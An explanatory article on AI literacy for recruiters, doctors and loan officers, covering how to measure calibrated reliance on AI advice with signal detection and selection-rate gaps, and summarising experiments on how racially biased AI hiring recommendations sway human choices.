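# AI literacy for decision makers: calibrating trust in AI advice and recognising unfamiliar bias

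## What AI literacy means for people who decide with AI advice

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill people need to understand, use and critically evaluate AI systems. Much of the early research on it concerned school pupils and the general public. Recruiters, doctors, loan officers and caseworkers now need it at work, where they make decisions about other people with AI advice. They have to follow the advice when it is right, reject it when it is wrong, and notice when it favours one social group over another.

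A recruiter has five résumés on screen, with an AI system's recommendations beside them, and must choose three people to interview for a job as a sales engineer. Four of the candidates are qualified and the fifth plainly is not. The recruiter has four minutes before the résumés disappear and the choices are due, or about a minute for each qualified candidate, which is roughly the pace of real résumé screening. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) put 528 people in this position, with the recommendations for some decisions rigged to favour candidates of one race. From a single screen, the recruiter can't easily tell whether the system picked a candidate because of their work history or their surname.

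### From general literacy to single cases

Long and Magerko (2020) give a widely used definition of AI literacy in *What is AI Literacy?*. After reviewing 150 documents, from university syllabuses to opinion polls, they described it as a set of competencies that let people critically evaluate AI technologies, communicate and collaborate with AI effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They grouped the competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. They left out programming because most people who deal with AI in daily life will not need to write code, and requiring it would put many learners off.

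A year later Ng, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizing AI literacy*, reviewed 30 peer-reviewed articles and proposed four aspects: know and understand, use and apply, evaluate and create, and ethical issues. The two schemes divide the subject differently, but in both, AI literacy includes being able to evaluate an AI system as well as operate it.

Long and Magerko's competency "AI's strengths and weaknesses" is the closest to the recruiter's problem. It means being able to identify which types of problem AI handles well and which it handles less well, and deciding on that basis when to use AI and when to use human skill. A manager needs this competency when deciding whether to buy a screening tool. Somebody else has already made that decision for the recruiter with four minutes. Even if the tool has an excellent record, it can be wrong about the fourth résumé, so the recruiter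 still has to judge whether its recommendation for that candidate is right.

Lists of AI's strengths and weaknesses also become outdated. In 2020 Long and Magerko listed most tasks involving creativity and knowledge transfer as human strengths, though they warned that AI was changing rapidly. That list is now partly out of date. It seems safer to teach people how to find out what a particular tool does well than to give them a list.

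Published accuracy figures are of limited use to decision makers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends educating users about what AI systems can and cannot do, but notes that test scores, such as 85% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, mean little to most of them. The paper proposes simplified summaries of expected performance instead. From such a summary, a recruiter might learn that a screening tool is right 85% of the time and expect about fifteen bad recommendations in every hundred, but she would still have to work out which ones were bad.

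A recruiter also differs from a general user in two other ways. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email can compare the result with what they wanted, and accepting a poor version mostly affects them. When a recruiter accepts a poor recommendation, it harms an applicant, and the recruiter may never find out because a rejected candidate doesn't get the chance to do the job well. Decision makers therefore need a more specific kind of literacy than the general definitions describe. They need to be able to judge single pieces of advice about other people, often without learning afterwards who was right.

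### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of following its advice or overriding it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies of how people use AI advice, argues for distinguishing the two. A caseworker may distrust a risk score but follow it anyway because the backlog leaves no time for anything else. Another may trust the system but still override it on a file she knows well.

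*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, however, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance itself, under uncertainty and with limited control. That definition suits a field whose experiments record what people do. For training, the distinction between trust and reliance is worth keeping, because a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of decisions.

People can rely on AI advice too much or too little. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when a loan officer turns down an applicant whom the system has correctly rated as able to repay.

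Suppose, though, that the doctor had already reached the same wrong diagnosis before she saw the AI's advice. Her decision would match the advice, but the advice may not have influenced it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only where a person began with the correct decision, saw wrong advice and changed their mind. Judging how far a person relies on AI requires some idea of what they would have decided alone.

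Behind the failures are two well-known tendencies:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own checking. A caseworker sees the word "eligible" and signs without opening the file.
- Algorithm aversion is the tendency to override algorithmic advice even when following it would do better. A recruiter saw the tool misjudge one candidate last spring and has ignored it ever since, although its choices turn out better than hers.

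Irlenbusch's survey concludes that people rely on AI selectively and according to context, which is evidence against dividing them into the credulous and the stubborn. Researchers have documented aversion after people see an algorithm make a mistake and, in other settings, "algorithm appreciation", a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. The same doctor might accept a medication alert without checking it and dismiss a sound risk score later that day. A course that teaches only caution would help her with the first problem and could make the second worse.

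Not every failure of reliance comes from one of the two tendencies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that over-reliance can also result from user error or from a wish to avoid responsibility for the outcome. A doctor may understand an AI's limits well and still accept its diagnosis because disagreeing would be hard to defend later. More instruction about AI will not change her incentives. Irlenbusch also cautions that some people resist AI on principle, out of concern for human agency or dignity, and that observers should not mistake this for irrational aversion.

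Calibration is the match between how far a person relies on AI advice and how good that advice is, both overall and case by case. A person can be well calibrated at one level but not the other. If a system is right nine times in ten, a loan officer who always follows it will also be right nine times in ten, which may well be better than she would do alone. But she will have caught none of its errors, and her review will have added nothing to the decision. Raees and Papangelis describe this as merely complying with the system. They reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

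### Bias with and against the stereotype

Group bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats equally qualified people from different social groups. Establishing it takes a pattern across many cases, because a single bad recommendation may be bad luck. That pattern is hard to spot for someone who sees only five cases at a time. A well-known example is an internal Amazon hiring tool that discriminated against female applicants, as Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018.

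The bias in the Amazon case ran in the direction most people would have guessed. Wilson and colleagues also studied bias in the opposite direction, and their terms for the two depend on status. Status here means the perceived standing of jobs and groups in a society, and implies nothing about the worth of the work or the people.

Wilson and colleagues classified jobs as high or low status by pay, because pay is the best predictor of how people rate an occupation's status. The high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, had average salaries of roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year. The low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, paid about $30,000 to $35,000. The researchers classified racial groups by the common American stereotype that associates White people with high status and other racial groups with lower status.

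Stereotype-congruent bias is group bias in the direction that the stereotype predicts. Stereotype-incongruent bias goes against it. Which candidates gain therefore depends on the job:

| Job | Congruent bias favours | Incongruent bias favours |
|---|---|---|
| High-status, such as construction manager | White candidates | Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates |
| Low-status, such as housekeeper | Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates | White candidates |

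The bottom row is easy to misread because a system that favours Black applicants for housekeeping jobs reproduces a stereotype by steering them towards those jobs.

The labels also fit some groups better than others, and what counts as "against the stereotype" depends partly on whose stereotype it is and how researchers measure it. In response to direct questions about competence, Wilson and colleagues' participants rated White people far above Black and Hispanic people, but almost level with Asian people. The implicit association test, a timed sorting task, still showed a stronger association of high status with White than with Asian identity.

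If an equally qualified candidate misses an interview because of race, a recruiter who meant to judge on qualifications has failed to do so, whichever race the AI advice favoured. This applies to incongruent bias too, although it might look harmless or even welcome. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that advice favouring non-White candidates for high-status jobs could reduce present disparities, or reverse them.

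### Why a person still signs

The usual answer to the risk of bad or biased advice is to keep a person in the decision, which engineers and regulators call having a "human in the loop". The reasons, according to Wilson and colleagues, are that a person can adapt to circumstances the designers did not foresee, answer for the outcome, and give reasons that the affected person can challenge. The arrangement is common in hiring. In a 2024 Resume Builder survey they cite, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

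*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes human oversight as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The report treats oversight during live operation as the most consequential kind because the reviewer can still stop an output before it affects anyone. It also states that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. It uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

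Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of how many people in hiring and medicine make decisions with AI advice, provided one separates general AI use from advice on specific cases.

SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR, rising to 60% among the largest, and 27% used it in recruiting. The recruiting figure includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, so it is an upper bound on the share of organisations that use AI advice in hiring decisions.

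The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of American physicians use at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who are only aware of such tools. The most common use is summarizing research and care standards. Assistive diagnosis, which is much closer to advice on a case, was at 17%, up from 12% in 2024.

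Adoption looks higher among hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of American acute care hospitals had predictive AI built into their patient record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments. The 71% figure is compatible with the AMA's, because a hospital can have such a system without every doctor there seeing or considering its output.

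The figures for public administration are large but less informative, because none of them separately counts caseworkers who see an AI recommendation when deciding a benefit claim. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports that over 70% of 3,335 public servants in ten countries used AI, according to a survey sponsored by Google. Much of that use is probably office work. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* describes a trade union survey of more than 2,000 British civil service managers, in which nearly two in three had used AI, and nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administrative tasks. New Zealand's government reports on Digital.govt.nz that most AI uses in its agencies were meant to help staff with efficiency and back-office work, though more than half also supported public-facing services directly or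 indirectly.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought of their recruitment tools as decision support because a person took part. The ICO judged that employers were in practice letting the tools decide. Its *Recruitment rewired* says that the employers came forward voluntarily and that this was not an audit, so the finding can't be treated as a national rate. It does show how easily an organisation can believe that a person is reviewing decisions when that person is only signing them off.

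Training has not kept pace with use. In the AMA's survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source, and only 11% of those with some training described it as "a lot". About 92% wanted more. Many recruiters may also lack a track record to judge AI advice by, since 56% of HR professionals surveyed by SHRM said their organisations do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

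The demand for training is clearer than what the training should contain. How can people learn to calibrate their trust, following good advice and rejecting bad advice case by case? Why can people who call the recommendations unimportant still be swayed by them, as Wilson and colleagues found? How can a course cover biases that people do not expect, such as advice that favours a stereotypically low-status group for a high-status job?

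## How to measure whether reliance on AI is well calibrated

Suppose a bank trains its loan officers to work with an AI system, and afterwards they follow its advice less often. They may have learned to spot its mistakes, or they may have become suspicious of all its advice, good or bad. To find out which, the bank has to measure how often they follow the advice when it is right and, separately, how often they follow it when it is wrong.

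### Error rates and influence

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that they reject. If a loan officer accepts 8 of 20 wrong recommendations, her over-reliance rate is 40%. If she rejects 8 of 80 correct ones, her under-reliance rate is 10%.

Over-reliance and under-reliance rates mean little on their own, since someone who rejects all advice, including correct advice, has an over-reliance rate of zero. Yet of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

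A stricter version of these rates requires the person to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* defines over-reliance this way, as starting out right and switching to wrong advice, and under-reliance as starting out wrong and keeping the mistake despite right advice. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants made a first and a final decision.

However, they do not all use the same denominator. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as a share of all cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. This gives a lower figure than dividing by only the disagreements in which the AI's advice was wrong, so over-reliance percentages from two studies may not be comparable.

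Two other common measures show how much AI advice influences people. One is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes her decision to match the AI's. It doesn't account for whether the advice was right, so a person who switches only when the advice is right can get the same score as one who switches only when it is wrong.

Weight of advice does a similar job for numerical estimates:

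weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 20%, the AI estimates 40% and she settles on 30%, her weight of advice is 0.5, because she moved halfway to the AI's estimate. The measure doesn't show whether that was wise, which depends on how good the AI's estimate was. It is also undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's, even though the advice may have made her more confident.

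### Discrimination ability and the criterion

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how well people tell a signal from noise, combines the two acceptance rates into two more useful numbers. The first is d′ (d-prime), which measures discrimination ability, or how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The second is the criterion, c, which measures her general readiness to accept advice:

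d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% lies in the middle, so its z is 0. A rate of 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1.

The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives a person an impression of how sound it is, and that she accepts advice whose apparent soundness is above some threshold. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sound too. The difference between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make, in standard deviations, is d′. A d′ of zero means that she cannot tell the two apart (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). The position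 of the threshold is c, which is negative if she tends to accept advice and positive if she tends to reject it. If she simply becomes more suspicious, she raises the threshold and accepts less of both kinds of advice, while d′ stays the same.

An AI advises on 100 cases, each with two possible decisions, and is right in 80 of them. A response is appropriate if the person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Person A accepts 90% of the advice and person B accepts 60%, both regardless of whether it is right. Person C accepts 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice.

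| Person | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Appropriate responses (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 2 | 74 | 0 | −1.28 |
| B | 48 | 8 | 56 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | 72 | 12 | 84 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would score 80, which is higher than both A and B. B catches four times as many errors as A but also rejects 32 good recommendations. Only C has learned to tell good advice from bad, and only C does better than the AI would have done alone.

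Overriding the AI improves accuracy when more than half of the advice a person rejects is wrong. C rejects 20 recommendations, 12 of them wrong, and gains four points over accepting everything. B rejects 40, only 8 of them wrong, and loses 24 points. Rejecting advice indiscriminately therefore lowers accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time. If the system were right in only 40 of 100 cases, B would score 48 and A 42.

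A warning could lower even C's score. Suppose a course makes her more reluctant to accept advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong, so her d′ stays the same. If her acceptance of wrong advice falls from 40% to 30%, her acceptance of right advice also falls, from 90% to about 84%, and her score drops from 84 to between 81 and 82. A trainer who looked only at over-reliance would count this as a success. It might be one if accepting a bad recommendation did much more harm than rejecting a good one, as it could in cancer screening. The example gives both errors equal weight, and anyone designing a real test has to decide whether that is reasonable.

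Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied both formulas to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by people ranging from dermatologists examining skin lesions to lay people judging deepfake videos. They counted only cases in which a person's own judgement conflicted with the advice. Four datasets did not record people's judgements before they saw the advice, so for those the researchers estimated its effect by comparing people who received advice with a separate group who did not.

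People accepted AI advice that contradicted their own judgement in 34% of cases when the advice was right and in about 20% when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were only weakly able to tell right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, which means they had a marked tendency to stick with their own judgement. The AI was right in roughly three out of five disagreements, so people would have scored higher by always accepting its advice.

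The datasets also differed in what people needed to learn. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so people could have improved simply by accepting more advice. In another task, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time alone, the AI was right 84% of the time, and c was already close to neutral. Encouraging this group to trust the AI more would have done little good, because they lacked discrimination ability.

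Both formulas fail when someone accepts all or none of the advice, because the z of 0% or 100% is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before calculating the rate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction can mislead when there is much more right advice than wrong. In the example above, it gives a person who accepts all 100 recommendations a d′ of about 0.5, although she has not distinguished right advice from wrong. Reporting the two acceptance rates alongside d′ is safer.

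### The average and the single case

Suppose person D knows the AI is right 80% of the time and therefore accepts 80% of its advice, chosen at random. Out of 100 recommendations, she accepts 64 right ones and rejects 4 wrong ones, for a score of 68. C also accepts 80 recommendations, but she scores 84 because she is better at choosing which ones to accept. D matches her reliance to the system's average accuracy, while C partly matches hers to the accuracy of each recommendation.

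*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of joint accuracy possible when an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the advice people override.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two problems by calculating how much each one reduces performance. They imagine an ideal decision maker who sees the person's own answer and the AI's answer and chooses between them as well as the available information allows. They then calculate how well she would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

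The difference between those two scores is the "reliance loss", the points lost by following the AI too much or too little overall. The remaining gap down to the real person's score is the "discrimination loss", the points lost by following it in the wrong cases. If the best possible score in the example is 100, C and D have no reliance loss because both accept the right number of recommendations. C's discrimination loss is 16 points and D's is 32.

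Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explaining the advice failed to help because it made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling these people to trust the AI less would not have fixed their main problem.

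Guo and colleagues also object that simple error rates count all mistakes equally. Following wrong advice is a small mistake if the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right, but a large one if the person was much more likely to be right.

How well a person discriminates between right and wrong AI advice also depends partly on the tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows with a mathematical model that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. So a low d′ may mean that the tool gives people too little information to tell when it is right, and more training may not fix that.

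### Following more without distinguishing better

An experiment with used-car prices shows why a rising score needs further checking. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All reported experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. Each person judged 16 listings with help from an AI that was right on 75% of them. The AI's advice was "multi-modal", meaning it drew on more than one kind of input, in this case photographs and technical specifications.

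The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a different interface. Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were correct:

| What participants saw | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% |
| Overall advice, plus separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications | 63.1% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 63.9% |
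| Overall advice and separate verdicts, each with an explanation | 66.9% |

In this table, people with the richest interface scored higher than the first group mostly because they accepted more advice, right and wrong, and three-quarters of it was right. Between the first group and the last, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose almost as much, from 56.2% to 64.6%. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the first group and 0.38 for the last, while c fell from about −0.31 to −0.56. Only a quarter of the trials involved wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Accepting all the advice would have scored 75%, well above the best group.

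Participants accepted more advice partly because the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, even though agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts agreed, showing them to participants raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model.

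The study's acceptance rates include decisions that participants would have reached alone, because they made a single decision on each listing with the advice already in view. A buyer who never looked at the advice but judged 90% of prices correctly could agree with 90% of the right advice and only 10% of the wrong advice. Her d′ would be about 2.6, although she had not relied on the AI. Recording participants' judgements before showing them the advice avoids this problem.

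### When nobody knows the right answer

Calculating the error rates and d′ requires knowing whether the advice was right. Mishra and colleagues had three automotive experts judge each listing without seeing the AI's advice. In the colonoscopy datasets that Berger and colleagues used, laboratory examination of the tissue established the diagnosis.

Everyday decisions rarely come with such answers. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. A recruiter has the same problem with rejected candidates. Neither can calculate complete over-reliance and under-reliance rates from ordinary records, so both need test cases whose answers experts have settled in advance.

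Language models make this harder because their output can be partly right or contain good arguments for both options. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests adding to the usual measures by recording whether people check what they read and running controlled studies with planted errors. For advice with no agreed right answer, it recommends assessing whether people achieved their goals, sometimes days or weeks later.

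### The gap in selection rates

Group bias needs another measure, because an AI can favour one group even when none of its recommendations is wrong by itself. Suppose a recruiter must choose three people to interview from four equally qualified candidates, two White and two Black. Any choice of three is defensible, but the AI recommends both White candidates and one of the Black candidates every time. A recruiter who follows it for 100 vacancies never picks an unqualified person, so her over-reliance rate is zero. Yet she selects all 200 White candidates and only 100 of the 200 Black candidates.

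The selection rate is the share of a group's qualified candidates whom the decision maker selects. The gap in selection rates is the difference between two groups' rates, here 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points.

To find out how much of a gap in selection rates comes from the AI's advice, a tester has to know what the recruiter would have done without it. Suppose she selects 78% of the White candidates and 72% of the Black candidates when working alone, a gap of 6 points. With the advice she selects 90% and 60%, a gap of 30 points, so the advice has added 24 points. Following it completely would have added 44, so she has moved a little over halfway from her own pattern to the AI's. This calculation is similar to weight of advice, which measures how far a person's estimate moves towards a recommended number.

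Testers should calculate the gap between White and Black candidates separately for high-status and low-status jobs. A system that favours White candidates by 20 points for construction manager and Black candidates by 20 points for housekeeper has a stereotype-congruent bias in both jobs. Pooling equal numbers of applicants for the two jobs gives a gap of zero, which hides the bias. Pooling also hides a stereotype-incongruent bias, which favours the opposite group in each job.

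Signal detection can still help measure whether people notice the bias. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that it applies to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Equal selection rates among equally qualified candidates is one such standard. A tester could then show reviewers biased and unbiased sets of recommendations and count how often they report a problem with each type. This test and the selection-rate gap measure different things, because a person may notice a bias and still follow the advice.

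The gap is easiest to interpret when the candidates are equally qualified, which testers can arrange by writing matched résumés. In a company's own records, differences in experience may explain part of the gap. A gap of zero is not proof of good judgement, because a recruiter who picks names at random will have a gap close to zero and will interview unqualified people too. Testers can check for both problems at once by including one plainly unqualified candidate in each set, as Wilson and colleagues did in their hiring experiment.

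## How biased AI recommendations change human decisions

Wilson and colleagues compared the hiring choices people made with biased AI recommendations to the choices people made without AI recommendations. They describe their experiment as the largest so far on how people make decisions with racially biased AI.

### The résumé-screening experiment

The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person chose candidates to interview for four jobs from a set of 16, either all high-status or all low-status. For each job, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two were White men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate had a work history in a different occupation, and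 the AI never recommended him.

ChatGPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the work histories. Forty other people rated how well each one suited the job, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings. They added names and memberships that signalled race, so a White candidate might be called Gary O'Brien and an Asian candidate might be treasurer of an Asian student union. They used only male candidates because earlier work had found larger disparities between races than between men and women when AI screens résumés.

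Participants saw no AI advice for their first vacancy. For the other three, the AI's recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The researchers based the moderate bias on real systems. They had three language models match résumés to job descriptions, took the top tenth of the résumés and counted how many belonged to candidates of each race. For high-status jobs, White candidates made up 83.5% of that top tenth when they competed with Black candidates, 76.5% when they competed with Asian candidates and 61% when they competed with Hispanic candidates. The researchers also created a reversed version, in which the AI preferred non-White candidates at the same rates.

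The AI that participants saw was a simulation, which let the team hold the bias at the rates they had measured, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, says in the same article that real hiring data is almost impossible to obtain because it is sensitive. Participants did not know that the AI might be biased. The researchers had told them only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and made decisions more efficient.

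Of the 2,300 screenings, the researchers discarded 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. They dropped another 429 because of an error in how often the AI had recommended each group to the first wave of participants. That left 1,526 screenings by 528 people.

The discarded choices give some idea of how carefully people read the résumés. Someone who copied the AI's two picks and chose the third person at random would have picked the unqualified candidate a third of the time. The overall rate was 15%, so many participants evidently read the résumés, though perhaps not all did.

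### What people chose

Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The main result is therefore a statistical model's estimate of the share of decisions in which White candidates got two of the three places, where 50% means no preference. The table compares this estimate with the share of AI recommendations that favoured White candidates, averaged over the three racial comparisons.

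| AI advice | High-status jobs: AI favoured White candidates | High-status jobs: people did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
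| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

For high-status jobs, people working alone chose White and non-White candidates almost equally often. When the AI was severely biased in line with the stereotype, favouring White candidates for these jobs, people chose White candidates 90.4% of the time. When it was severely biased against the stereotype, they did so 9.3% of the time. In both cases people moved 81% of the way from their own pattern to the AI's, so the advice was just as influential when it went against the stereotype. For low-status jobs, the AI had slightly less influence. People moved 74% of the way to its pattern when it favoured White candidates and 67% when it favoured non-White candidates.

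Selection rates show the effect more clearly than the 90% figure. That figure is not the share of chosen candidates who were White, since at most two of each person's three choices could be White. Without AI, each qualified candidate for a high-status job had about a 75% chance of an interview, whatever his race. Under severe bias towards White candidates, a White candidate's chance rose to about 95% and a non-White candidate's fell to about 55%. This gap of 40 percentage points is close to the 50 points there would have been if everyone had followed the AI.

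Under moderate bias, people's choices came within two percentage points of the AI's rate for high-status jobs. This matching average doesn't show that people followed the advice on each screen, though Wilson and colleagues take it as evidence of very close adherence. The severe conditions show adherence more clearly because every recommendation pointed the same way.

All four shifts away from the no-AI result were statistically significant for high-status jobs, and three were for low-status jobs. The exception was the shift under moderate bias towards non-White candidates, perhaps because people working without AI already slightly favoured them.

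The no-AI screening always came first, but practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain the later change in people's choices. The neutral condition came at a random point among the later screenings, and choices for high-status jobs were still almost evenly split. Completing an implicit association test first made choices somewhat less stereotyped. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant could still be swayed by them.

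The table is organised by which group the advice favoured because the paper's labels are confusing for low-status jobs. The paper's severe "congruent" condition favoured non-White candidates for those jobs, as the stereotype predicts. Its moderate "congruent" condition favoured White candidates, because the real language models had favoured them for low-status jobs too. The two "incongruent" conditions also favoured different groups from each other.

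People followed the AI under both moderate and severe congruent bias. They favoured White candidates 70.4% of the time under moderate bias and 13.8% under severe bias, so a reader relying on the labels could wrongly think they had resisted the stronger bias. Under this design, everyone screening for low-status jobs also saw the AI lean towards White candidates in one biased condition and towards non-White candidates in the other, which may have made it harder for them to notice any bias.

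### Was following the AI just a tie-break?

Participants lost nothing by following the AI, because they had to leave out one of four equally qualified candidates and received $8.65 whatever they chose. When qualifications don't separate the candidates, a recommendation is as good a reason as any for choosing between them. A person who accepted the AI's two picks and added a third qualified candidate would have fully reproduced its severe bias, without holding any view about race or even thinking the AI was especially good.

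They also had little evidence that anything was wrong. Each participant saw only one severely biased screen, and an AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both White candidates one time in six.

The AI in the experiment never recommended the unqualified person, so over-reliance in the strict sense could not occur. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will follow a biased AI when it recommends a clearly weaker candidate. A follow-up could make the favoured candidates slightly weaker in each round and record when people stop following the advice. It would also help to let participants choose as many candidates as they liked, since Wilson and colleagues required an uneven choice.

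The tie-break explanation makes the participants look more reasonable, but it does not help the applicants. Any employer with more qualified applicants than interview places has to make choices like these. If the same tool breaks ties for hundreds of vacancies and always disfavours the same group, that group loses interviews it would have had without the tool.

It is also unclear whether professional recruiters would behave the same way. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, attributes the result to recruiters, but the participants were members of the public. When asked about their experience of hiring or managing people, the largest group (39.2%) said they had a small amount. In an exploratory analysis, hiring experience did not help predict who followed the AI. That is mildly reassuring about the result, but a three-point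 question about experience is no substitute for studying people who screen résumés every day. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters, and for tests with AI systems that score candidates instead of only recommending some of them.

### Professionals who seldom followed the advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

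The applicants in this experiment were real people. In February 2023, 528 members of the public (coincidentally the same number as in the American study) completed two tasks. In the first, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the second, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender.

That summer, the professionals tried to pick the applicants who had done best. HR staff chose whom to "hire" for the adding task, and bankers chose whom to "lend" the 100 points. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. They knew only the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had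 performed.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had a "generic" AI, which used all six characteristics and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed each applicant's overall grade and a grade for each characteristic the AI used. A professional with the generic AI could therefore see that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman.

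The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but not very often. Even when the overall grades differed by two, the largest possible difference, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

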